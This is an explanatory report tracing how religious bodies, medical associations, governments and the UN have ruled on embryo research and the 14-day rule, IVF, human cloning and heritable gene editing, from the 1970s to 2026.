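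The scientists could also point to a new test that checked IVF embryos for inherited diseases before they were placed in the womb, so that couples at risk need not face an abortion. Edwards and Steptoe had made such testing one of the two main aims of their 1971 application, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, but the referees had shown no enthusiasm. News of the first pregnancies after such tests broke just before the Commons voted in April 1990, and members approved research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. It forbids keeping an embryo in the laboratory after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first.

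About a dozen countries wrote the limit into law, and others put it in guidelines. In the United States there was never much federally funded embryo research for it to govern. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, renewing the ban every year. In 1999 Clinton's bioethics commission recommended an exception so that scientists could obtain stem cells from spare embryos, but Congress did not make one.

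### Reopening the limit

For a quarter of a century the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long, and this surely helped it last. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days, and stopped because of the rule.

Some scientists then began to ask for permission to grow embryos beyond 14 days. The main organs start to form and many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks, which researchers can hardly observe. After about 28 days they can study tissue from abortions. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took growth beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. It proposed that regulators consider such projects case by case, wherever the law allows them and the public broadly agrees. This reopened a settled position that the society had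 held since 2006.

The Dutch government's health council recommended a 28-day limit for embryo research in 2023. The UK regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, came to the same view in late 2024, but only Parliament can change UK law.

Opponents see this as proof that the limit was never a principle. They argue that if scientists move it as soon as it stops them doing something, they may later move a 28-day limit too. Supporters reply that Warnock's committee chose a compromise for the science of its time, and that Parliament can judge whether the benefits have changed. Opponents have the stronger case on the narrow point, since what McLaren told the committee about twins and nerve cells is still true. But the committee never claimed that biology alone determined the limit.

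### The late American positions

Southern Baptists had opposed research that destroys embryos since a resolution of June 1999, nearly 21 years after Louise Brown's birth. They said nothing formal about IVF itself until a court case forced them to address it.

On 16 February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that frozen embryos are children under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of minors. Several couples had sued after a hospital patient wandered into a clinic's storage room and dropped their embryos. Several clinics stopped treatment at once for fear of lawsuits. Within three weeks the state's legislators, most of them conservatives who opposed abortion, gave clinics legal immunity but did not overturn the court's ruling that embryos are children.

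In June 2024, almost forty-six years after the first IVF birth, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution on reproductive technologies. They affirmed the right to life of every embryo and called on Southern Baptists to use only technologies that respect that right, "especially in the number of embryos generated" by IVF. They also encouraged couples to adopt frozen embryos, which they estimated at a million or more in the United States. At least one delegate who had a child through IVF spoke against the resolution.

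The Southern Baptist vote opposed the way clinics usually practise IVF, though many newspapers reported it as a vote against IVF itself. A Southern Baptist couple could still fertilise one or two eggs and transfer every embryo. The Vatican rejects this "simple case", so the two churches disagree about IVF even though they agree about embryos.

By contrast, President Donald Trump ordered his staff in February 2025 to find ways of making IVF cheaper. In October he announced a deal with a drug company to cut the price of fertility medicines. He also announced guidance to help employers offer fertility benefits, but did not require insurers to pay for them. The discounted drugs went on sale through a government website in early 2026. Trump had no federal bioethics commission to advise him. The American Catholic bishops objected that IVF freezes or destroys human beings.

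The Vatican has lately said more about surrogacy than about IVF. In April 2024 its doctrinal department condemned surrogacy in *Dignitas Infinita*, a declaration on human dignity, and Leo XIV repeated the condemnation in his annual speech to diplomats in January 2026. Neither changed the Vatican's 1987 teaching.

### The public's view

Americans formed a view of IVF sooner than most institutions did. The Ethics Advisory Board reproduced two polls from the months after Louise Brown's birth. Gallup found that 60% favoured IVF. In a Harris poll of 1,501 women, 85% said it should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children. But 63% of the same women wanted doctors to wait until research had shown whether IVF caused birth defects, and half opposed federal funding for that research.

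Support has grown since. In a Pew survey of April 2024, 70% of American adults called access to IVF a good thing and 8% a bad thing. Roughly two-thirds of Catholics approved, despite sixty-eight years of papal opposition, as did 63% of white evangelicals. The Southern Baptist messengers voted two months later. Gallup found that year that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying frozen embryos. The messengers drew much the same distinction, so their position was closer to public opinion than the headlines suggested.

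### Agreement on treatment, disagreement on embryos

On IVF for a married couple using their own egg and sperm, the panel reached consensus only in June 2024, when the Southern Baptist Convention became the fourth of the six bodies to accept it. That consensus depends on reading the Baptists' conditions as a qualified yes. It came late partly because Israel's Chief Rabbinate never formally approved IVF, although Israeli rabbis were supervising the practice by October 1987. The Ethics Advisory Board, the Fiqh Academy and the World Medical Association had all accepted it by then. The Holy See has disagreed throughout, and its disagreement with the other bodies is stable because all the positions except the Baptists' are long settled.

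There is no consensus on the use of donors in IVF. The Holy See and the Fiqh Academy forbid it, for related reasons about marriage and descent, and the World Medical Association does not. Within Islam, Khamenei's permission and the Sunni prohibition have coexisted for more than twenty-five years.

Embryo research divides the panel most evenly. The federal commissions accepted it, as did the World Medical Association by 2006 at the latest. The Holy See and the Southern Baptist Convention reject it. The Fiqh Academy told doctors in 1990 to fertilise only as many eggs as they needed and to let any surplus die naturally, which leaves little room for experiments. Other Sunni opinion is more permissive, and *Modern Assisted Reproductive Technologies and Bioethics in the Islamic Context* lists donation to research among the acceptable uses of spare embryos. The 14-day rule was an agreement among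 people who already accepted some research, so it did not resolve this division, and a longer limit would need the same people's agreement again.

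## Human cloning

Institutions divided over cloning embryos for research, much as they had over research on spare IVF embryos. But most of the panel gave the same answer in under four months on whether anyone may create a cloned child, although no human clone existed.

Both uses start with somatic cell nuclear transfer, in which a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell. If the egg then begins to divide, it forms an embryo with almost exactly the same genes as the person who supplied the body cell.

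### From Dolly to the commission's report

The British newspaper The Observer broke the news of Dolly on 23 February 1997, a day before the official announcement. On 24 February President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for its report. On 4 March he barred federal agencies from funding human cloning and urged private laboratories to refrain from it voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2005) explains that the funding ban extended to the whole government a restriction Congress had already placed on the health department.

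In May the World Medical Association's Council, meeting in Paris, became the first of the panel's bodies to respond to Dolly, taking less than eleven weeks to ask researchers for a voluntary pause. A few days later the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's member governments, called copying human beings ethically unacceptable. According to SUNS (1997), a news bulletin on trade and development, the Assembly also told the organisation's director-general to study the implications and report back within a year.

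The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) reached President Clinton on 9 June, two weeks late. The commissioners considered only the use of nuclear transfer to create a child, and set aside cloned embryos for research because these raised no new ethical issue. Even so, their chairman, Harold Shapiro, told Clinton that they could not agree on all the ethical questions.

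The commissioners did agree that the technique, which had given the Scottish team one lamb from 277 eggs, would expose a fetus and a child to unacceptable risks. They thought these risks might be enough to justify a ban for the time being, even if people had a right to try to have children this way.

The commissioners described the deeper worries about cloning without ruling on them. A child who was somebody's delayed twin might have a weaker sense of being an individual. Parents might start to treat children as objects, and cloning could bring back a form of eugenics. The considerations in favor of allowing it were privacy, scientific freedom and people's right to decide how to have children. Some religious thinkers told the commission that cloning a child was wrong in itself, while others could accept it in some circumstances.

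The commissioners wrote that "time is an ally." They recommended a federal law against creating a cloned child, with a sunset clause so that Congress would have to reconsider the matter after three to five years.

Pat Mooney, who ran a campaign group critical of the biotechnology industry (now the ETC Group), complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to safety, according to a statement on the group's website. Baptist Press, the Southern Baptists' news service, pointed out that private clinics would still be able to clone embryos. Mooney was right that a safety argument no longer applies once the technique is safe, but the commission's eighteen members, who held different moral views, could all accept that argument within fifteen weeks. The President's Commission had used a similar method in 1981, when it recommended a legal standard for death without explaining what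 death is. Alexander Capron, its executive director, was also a member of the 1997 commission.

Clinton sent Congress a bill on the day he received the report. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), he also promised further review of the ethics and the science. Congress did not pass the bill.

### The other positions of 1997

The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution On Genetic Technology And Cloning* (1997), from its meeting in Dallas held from 17 to 19 June, urged Congress to ban human cloning and to work for a worldwide ban. Its premise was that each person's genetic code is unique and is part of being made in the image of God. Identical twins are a counterexample, since Ronald and Richard Herrick had the same genes and nobody thought either was less of a person for it.

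On 22 June the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, agreed in Denver on the need to prohibit the use of nuclear transfer to create a child. Their communiqué was not binding and did not mention cloned embryos for research.

The Vatican had already rejected cloning in *Donum Vitae*, so it did not need a new ruling. Its objection was the same as to IVF between spouses, that the child would be produced without the couple's union. That June, the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope but cannot teach on the Church's behalf, published *Reflections on Cloning*. The Academy argued that cloning would give some people control over the biological identity of others and would confuse kinship, since a woman could be her own mother's twin sister.

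The Muslim jurists of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, who met in Jeddah from 28 June to 3 July, shared the concern about kinship. They held that science must not undermine parenthood or marriage. In the same resolution they extended the Academy's 1986 ruling on IVF by prohibiting anyone outside the couple from supplying a womb, egg, sperm or body cell.

The jurists rejected the popular objection that cloners are playing God, reasoning that moving a nucleus is not creation, even in part. They permitted the cloning of microbes, plants and animals for the general good. They also asked Muslim governments to stop foreign companies and researchers from using their countries as testing grounds.

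In November the World Medical Association's General Assembly endorsed its Council's resolution. On 11 November UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which lists reproductive cloning among the practices contrary to human dignity that governments should not permit. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty against human cloning in January 1998, but Langlois notes that only 23 of its 47 member states had ratified it by 2016.

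The panel reached consensus in June 1997, when the Southern Baptists voted after the Holy See, the World Medical Association and the federal commission had taken their positions. The Fiqh Academy joined them two weeks later. The Chief Rabbinate appears to have issued no formal ruling on cloning, although Israel's parliament banned reproductive cloning in 1999, initially for five years.

This consensus was only that nobody should try to clone a person yet. The three religious bodies ruled it out for good, but the doctors and the federal commissioners did not. If only permanent rejections count, consensus came in July 2002, when George W. Bush's bioethics council unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning with no time limit.

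### The people who wanted clones

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced that he would clone a human being. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. The company promised genetic tests but never released them. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos, also claimed to have placed cloned embryos in women. Nobody confirmed Antinori's reported pregnancies, and Zavos said an attempt he had announced in January 2004 had failed.

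Some scholars defended reproductive cloning in principle. The lawyer John Robertson argued that the freedom to have children could cover cloning for some infertile couples. Leon Kass, who later chaired Bush's council, replied that people's repugnance at cloning expressed a wisdom they could not fully put into words. His critics answered that many people had also recoiled from heart transplants and IVF at first, then got used to them.

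### Research cloning

Scientists hoped that research cloning would provide replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject, because the tissue would be grown from the stem cells of an embryo with the patient's own genes. Extracting those cells destroys the embryo at about five days, well within the 14-day rule. People who accepted some embryo research therefore had little reason to object, while those who believed that an embryo has a right to life saw its destruction as killing.

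In November 2001 an American company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced the first cloned human embryos, none of which developed beyond a few cells. Two days later the World Medical Association issued *WMA Strongly Condemns The Cloning Of Humans* (2001), which said the association had always strongly opposed cloning human beings "for whatever reason". This overstated its 1997 resolution, which had only asked researchers to wait. The association's *WMA Statement on Assisted Reproductive Technologies* (2006) opposed cloning people but told doctors to follow national law on cloning embryos for stem cells.

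The Southern Baptist Convention rejected both reproductive and research cloning. Its *On Human Cloning* (2001) argued that research cloning would either destroy embryos or lead to secret attempts at a birth in a doctor's office. The Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) judged research cloning even more serious than reproductive cloning, because scientists would create embryos in order to destroy them. President Bush's bioethics council unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but voted ten to seven for a four-year moratorium on research cloning.

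The Fiqh Academy's position on research cloning is unclear. Its 1997 resolution defines cloning as giving birth to one or more living beings, so it arguably does not cover embryos that never leave the laboratory. BioEdge's *Muslim scholars debate therapeutic cloning* reported on a draft Islamic code of medical ethics that would have allowed research cloning and prohibited reproductive cloning. The American Medical Association also accepted research cloning. Susman noted in *Doctors endorse research cloning* that this put a normally conservative body at odds with the Bush administration. The panel has no consensus on research cloning.

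Some of the urgency rested on false results. In 2004 and 2005 a team in Seoul under Hwang Woo-suk reported that it had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. In January 2006 his university concluded that the team had fabricated the evidence. Researchers in Oregon succeeded in 2013, but by then many laboratories were using a 2006 method that turns adult cells into something like embryonic stem cells without making an embryo. Research cloning became less important to scientists, but the moral disagreement remained.

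### The United Nations, 2001 to 2005

France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly in 2001 for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. That December, the Assembly set up a committee open to all member states, which first met in February 2002. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that the two governments left research cloning for later. Both had banned it at home, but they knew that a treaty that also covered research cloning could not win wide enough support.

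The United States, Spain and the Holy See, a UN observer, wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. They worried that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable. Countries that allowed or planned research cloning, such as Britain, would not sign a total ban. Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, but some preferred no treaty to one that left research cloning legal. Their support for a ban on reproductive cloning was also their best bargaining tool, and they probably thought they could wait because nobody was close to cloning a baby.

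By autumn 2003 there were two rival drafts. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists 45 countries, including the United States, behind the proposal for a total ban, and 14, including Britain, China and Japan, behind the other. On 6 November Iran, speaking for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter until 2005. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. A month later the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

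Delegates gave up on a treaty at the end of 2004 and worked on a non-binding declaration instead. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. (The Center for Genetics and Society gives 87 votes in favour, but the UN's own record lists 84.) France and Germany had started the talks together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Spain had sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration after a change of government.

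The declaration calls on governments to ban human cloning in every form "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. This wording lets each government decide whether research cloning violates human dignity and therefore whether the ban covers it. The British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, called the declaration ambiguous and likely to cause confusion. The Progress Educational Trust reported that many Islamic countries abstained because there was no agreement on whether embryonic stem cell research was legitimate medicine or the destruction of human life.

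Linking reproductive and research cloning also kept the US Congress from passing a ban. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill against both, but it stalled in the Senate. Critics there and elsewhere said it would cut patients off from new treatments. The United States still has no federal law against creating a cloned child.

### UNESCO tries again

In 2008 UNESCO's director-general asked its International Bioethics Committee to reconsider a treaty on human cloning, following a United Nations University report on whether reproductive cloning was inevitable. The committee's working group reversed its advice twice, and in 2011 the committee gave up without adopting anything.

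Langlois, who attended meetings in 2010 and 2011, describes a disagreement between the committee's independent experts, who wanted a ban in 2010, and the governments, which have the final say. In October 2010 the American delegation was perplexed that a treaty was under discussion again, and Germany and Brazil preferred no change. One expert asked them why a treaty they had considered timely in 2001 was now premature.

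The committee's outgoing chair thought agreement would always be impossible because the dispute was fundamentally about the status of the early embryo. Langlois puts more weight on procedure. The committee's public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour, and the committee understood consensus so strictly that every member had a veto. She contrasts this with international bodies that set technical standards, which consider consensus reached if members have considered all the views and tried to reconcile them.

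Neither the dispute over embryos nor UNESCO's procedures fully explains why there is no binding global ban on reproductive cloning. The 2011 draft left research cloning to national governments, which should have avoided that dispute, but the experts still disagreed, partly because some doubted that sharing somebody's genes would harm a clone. UNESCO then improved its procedures, and in 2015 the experts again asked for a binding ban. Governments called the recommendations "pertinent and timely", but nobody started drafting a treaty.

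### Opinion since 1997

In a 1997 poll for CNN, USA Today and Gallup, 88% of Americans said human cloning was morally wrong. In May 2026, 86% still thought so and 9% considered it morally acceptable (Gallup 2026). Only extramarital affairs, at 7%, ranked lower among the twenty behaviours in the survey. Gallup's figure for cloning was 7% in 2001 and peaked at 16% in 2018. Kass's critics expected repugnance to fade, and so far it has not. But Americans got used to IVF as families had children through it, and they have had no such experience with cloning.

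Americans are more divided about cloning for research. In January 2003, 59% wanted to ban human cloning altogether and 34% would have allowed it for research. When Gallup asked about particular uses, 59% favoured cloning organs or body parts for transplants, but only 34% favoured cloning embryos for medical research. Many respondents may not have realised that cloning organs would probably have depended on research with cloned embryos.

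No member of the panel has dropped its opposition to reproductive cloning. The Fiqh Academy reviewed its rulings on genetics in 2019 and left the cloning ban unchanged. The World Medical Association did not settle its position until October 2005, more than eight years after Dolly, when it replaced its temporary resolution with the *WMA Statement on Genetics and Medicine*. In the 2009 amended version, it still wrote that it "currently opposes" reproductive cloning. It removed "currently" in 2019, when it revised the statement as the *WMA Declaration of Reykjavik*.

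## Gene editing

Most institutions that have ruled on editing the genes of future children have opposed it with a qualifier, such as "at this time" or "in its current state". The World Medical Association qualified its opposition to cloning people in the same way until 2019. That qualifier mattered little, because hardly anyone had a good reason to clone a child. Heritable editing might spare some families a fatal disease, so it matters a great deal whether these institutions mean "never" or "not until it is safe".

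### A line older than the tools

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into the DNA of another. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories to postpone the riskiest of these experiments because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk. The pause had lasted seven months. AI researchers have since used the meeting as a model, but its organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out the question of altering people.

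Religious leaders raised that question five years later. On 20 June 1980, four days after the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium, the general secretaries of national Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Jimmy Carter. They warned that no government body was properly overseeing a technology that would tempt people to play God. The President's Commission, which was also working on the definition of death, replied in November 1982 with the report *Splicing Life*. The theologians it consulted saw questions of responsibility but no reason to forbid gene splicing. The commissioners thought gene therapy on a patient's body cells was much like any other new treatment, but urged far more caution about changes that children would inherit.

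Others soon made the same distinction. In October 1983 John Paul II told the World Medical Association that strictly therapeutic treatment of genetic defects was desirable in principle. In 1985 the committee that reviewed gene therapy proposals for the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would consider treatments of body cells but not, "at present", heritable ones. The World Medical Association set conditions for gene replacement in October 1987. Doctors gave the first approved gene therapy in September 1990, to a four-year-old girl with an immune disorder. Regulators tightened their supervision after an eighteen-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a Philadelphia trial in 1999, but no member of the panel appears to have withdrawn its acceptance.

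The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, opened for signature in April 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of descendants. The ban on heritable changes has no end date. Twenty-nine states have ratified the treaty, according to *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Andorno, Baylis and colleagues, 2020). Britain never signed because it found the convention too strict on embryo research, and Germany never signed because it found it too lax.

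The line between heritable and non-heritable editing exists because a patient can agree to a risk whose harm ends with them, while a heritable mistake passes to descendants who never agreed to it.

### Religious rulings before 2015

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith addressed heritable genetic changes in *Dignitas Personae* (2008), seven years before anyone reported editing a human embryo. It accepted somatic therapy if the risks were proportionate to the disease and the patient consented. It judged heritable therapy "in its current state" morally illicit because nobody could yet fully control the risks to future children, and because therapy on an embryo requires IVF, which the Church rejects.

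Better tools could remove the danger of heritable gene editing but not the Vatican's objection to IVF. EWTN's *Reflection on Dignitatis Personae* separates the objections to heritable therapy itself from those about the embryos that experiments would destroy. If doctors could correct a man's sperm-producing cells inside his body, only the argument from risk would remain. The Vatican's position on editing embryos is therefore permanent, but its position on editing the parents' own cells could change if the procedure became safe. The Congregation rejected genetic enhancement separately, because it would encourage a eugenic mentality and nobody could say which traits counted as improvements.

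The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which had banned cloning within months, took fifteen years over gene therapy. Its jurists first postponed a decision in *Heredity, Genetic Engineering, and the Human Genome* (1998). The Muslim World League's academy in Mecca ruled that same year, allowing genetic engineering to prevent or cure disease but not to improve human offspring, according to the fatwa site Islamweb. The Fiqh Academy postponed its decision again in *Genetic Engineering and the Human Genome from an Islamic Perspective* (2012) and asked for a specialist seminar, which met in Jeddah in February 2013.

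The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's November 2013 ruling, *Heredity, Genetic Engineering and Human Genome*, allowed somatic treatment if it was likely to heal the patient or relieve pain, but banned it for changing someone's appearance. It prohibited treatment of reproductive cells "in their present form" because of the danger and the possibility of mixing lineages. The concern about lineage makes sense if the new gene comes from a third person, but it hardly applies to an edit that corrects a couple's own DNA.

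In November 2019 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy considered CRISPR by name. Its jurists would allow genome editing for medical purposes, under strict regulation, once the competent bodies had certified it as safe and effective. They did not say whether this included reproductive cells, but they confirmed the 2013 resolution, so the earlier prohibition presumably stands. Ghaly (2019), in *Islamic Ethical Perspectives*, noted that genome editing had received less attention in Islamic debates than genetic testing.

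The Southern Baptist Convention appears to have opposed heritable modification as early as June 2006, in a resolution on technologies that alter the human species. The Chief Rabbinate appears to have issued no formal ruling, though individual rabbis have tended to be open to edits that would prevent disease.

### From the first edited embryos to the first edited children

In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to turn CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a cheap editing tool. A short strand of RNA, which scientists can make to order, guides an enzyme to the matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts both strands. When the cell repairs the cut, it either disables the gene or copies in a sequence that the scientists supply. Earlier tools needed a custom-built protein for each target.

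In April 2015 Junjiu Huang's team in Guangzhou reported using CRISPR on 86 human embryos to try to repair the gene behind beta-thalassaemia, a blood disorder. The team chose embryos that could not have become babies because two sperm had entered the egg. Only a few embryos took up the intended change. The enzyme also cut DNA in the wrong places, and some embryos were mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells.

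That December the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organisers wrote that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad societal consensus about the proposed use, but they supported laboratory research.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies opposed trials for the time being but set out conditions under which they could become acceptable. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), the committee concluded that trials had to wait for peer-reviewed laboratory evidence. Even then, regulators should consider them only for compelling medical reasons, where there were no reasonable alternatives, and under strict oversight.

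On 25 November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. Their father had HIV, and He had tried to disable *CCR5*, a gene the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors could already prevent infection from the father by washing his sperm, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little or no medical benefit. The second summit opened in Hong Kong two days later, and He defended his work there. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, a third edited child was also born, and He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan.

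The Hong Kong organisers condemned the experiment, the worst breach of the 2015 position, but within days of learning of it they also loosened that position. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes their closing statement, in which they wrote that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials.

### The moratorium debate

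In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included Berg, who had organised Asilomar, and Charpentier. They proposed that no country allow edited pregnancies for an initial period of perhaps five years. After that, a government could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, weighed the case openly and judged that its society broadly agreed. The signatories supported somatic treatment and laboratory research on embryos.

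The presidents of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society replied that they shared the concerns, but they did not endorse a moratorium. They promised an international commission to define criteria for trials, and repeated that societies must reach a broad consensus before any decision. Robert Lechler, president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, agreed in its *President's reaction* that clinical use should remain prohibited, but called the word "moratorium" unhelpful and any fixed term "largely arbitrary". The two sides agreed on what doctors could do in 2019 but disagreed about whether to set a date for reconsidering it.

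The promised commission reported in September 2020. The National Academies and the Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) recommended against any pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones. It would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy child genetically related to them both.

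Few couples would qualify for heritable genome editing. In Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), geneticist Michèle Ramsay gives the example of two carriers of cystic fibrosis. Each of their embryos has a 75% chance of not having the disease, so doctors can test the embryos and transfer a healthy one. Every embryo would inherit a disease only in exceptionally rare cases, such as when both parents have the same recessive disease.

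Andorno, Baylis and their colleagues had warned against this direction in January 2020. They argued that going ahead, as a small but vocal group of scientists and bioethicists urged, would abandon a restraint that the laws of more than fifty countries required.

The World Medical Association adopted its Statement on Human Genome Editing in October 2020, five and a half years after the first edited embryos. Like the summit organisers, it treated heritable editing as a matter for research and international agreement, not yet for patients. In July 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization published a governance framework without a ban of its own. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, the committee wanted a registry of trials, a confidential way to report malpractice and a review after three years, but nobody had published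 that review by the end of 2025. At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" because neither the safety standards nor the rules for responsible use were in place.

These texts differ more in how long their bans last than in what they forbid. The Oviedo Convention indefinitely bans any intervention meant to change descendants' genomes, and a Council of Europe committee decided in 2022 to leave that wording unchanged. The summit organisers ruled out edited pregnancies until certain conditions were met, though the conditions varied between summits. The 2019 signatories proposed a ban that would have expired in 2024 if governments had adopted it. None of these texts prohibits scientists from editing embryos that will never be transferred to a womb, whereas the Vatican forbids that too.

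### What countries forbid

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* and found relevant laws, guidelines or treaties in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that seventy countries prohibited heritable editing and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions. The others had no clear stance, and none explicitly permitted it. There was less agreement about editing embryos purely for research, which eleven countries permitted, twenty-three prohibited and fifty-six did not address.

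The Center campaigns against heritable editing, but Wits University still reported in November 2026 that no country's law explicitly permits it. Some of the bans are less secure than the count suggests. The US ban is a clause in the annual budget, first passed in December 2015, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to transfer an edited embryo. Congress has to renew it every year.

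### Ten more years

On 27 May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine of the University of Pennsylvania said that scientists did not have the tools to make heritable editing safe and would not for at least a decade. David Barrett, who runs the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, said there was no compelling medical need for it. The organisations wanted governments to strengthen their bans, and wanted funders and universities to deny money and recognition to anyone who broke them.

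The organisations' members develop somatic treatments and fear that a scandal over edited babies would discredit the whole field. This may explain why an industry group asked for a longer pause than the scientists and ethicists had proposed in 2019, though Levine could still be right about safety.

That autumn, soon after the call, Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, announced about $30 million for research into editing embryos to prevent disease. In November the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* renewed the call on behalf of all three organisations. It set three conditions, without dates, to be met before any heritable editing: robust rules, a compelling medical justification and safety data from several generations of primates. Macaques take about four years to mature, so meeting the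 last condition alone could take longer than the ten-year moratorium.

### South Africa's guideline

In May 2024 South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council added a section on heritable editing to its research guidelines. Few people noticed until October, when Baylis and Hasson (2024) wrote in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that the country appeared to be the first to explicitly permit creating genetically modified children.

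The lawyers who defend the section dispute this. Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, argue that the council was only planning for a time when editing might be safe. Researchers would have needed a compelling medical reason and the health minister's approval, and would have had to monitor the children over the long term. Thaldar and colleagues concede that the council never defined how safe editing had to be and consulted only research ethics committees, not geneticists or the public.

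The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was already illegal. South Africa's National Health Act forbids people to manipulate genetic material, or to engage in activities such as nuclear transfer, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". Critics think the cloning phrase doesn't limit the ban on manipulation, which would therefore cover editing. Thaldar and colleagues reply that the phrase limits both bans, and that otherwise the Act would outlaw IVF and DNA sequencing. They also point out that Baylis's 2020 survey recorded no relevant South African law, although Parliament passed the Act in 2003. Their reading is more convincing, but it shows only that the Act doesn't ban editing, not that the council was wise to describe a path to clinical trials.

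The council soon retreated. In November 2024 it confirmed that heritable editing remained illegal (Daily Maverick, *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA*, 2024). The next month the national society for human genetics held a meeting and then backed a moratorium. According to Thaldar and colleagues, the meeting's expert panel included no defender of the guideline. In 2025 the council replaced the section with a short paragraph promising wider consultation. That consultation began in October 2026 with a national meeting in Pretoria, which reached no decision. Thaldar argued there that the constitutional right to make reproductive decisions should cover heritable editing, citing a recent court ruling that struck down a ban on choosing a child's sex through IVF.

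The guideline had lasted about a year. Its safeguards resembled those of the US academies in 2017, but a national council had now put them into official rules. Much of the public debate treated the possibility of conditional approval as approval.

### Base editing in 2026

CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which is especially dangerous in embryos because they often repair the break badly and can lose large pieces of chromosomes. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA and cuts only one strand. In June 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University released a study, published in *Nature* that September, that used base editing on human embryos at two well-understood sites, one in a gene that affects cholesterol and one in genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin. As IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains, the embryos repaired single-strand damage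 well but double-strand breaks much less reliably.

Scientific American reported that the embryos survived only when the researchers delivered the editor as a protein, that they stopped developing when it was delivered as RNA, and that most of the edited embryos were mosaics. Mosaicism is especially hard to rule out, because researchers can test only a sample of an embryo's cells without destroying it. An edit meant to prevent liver disease could fail if the untested cells that form the liver had missed it. Egli's team called any move to the clinic premature.

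In the same month, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported that the cells that form the body need the gene *NANOG*, which they had switched off in embryos using base editing. They worked under a licence from the British regulator, kept the embryos for no more than six and a half days, and noted that using edited embryos to prevent inherited disease would be illegal in Britain.

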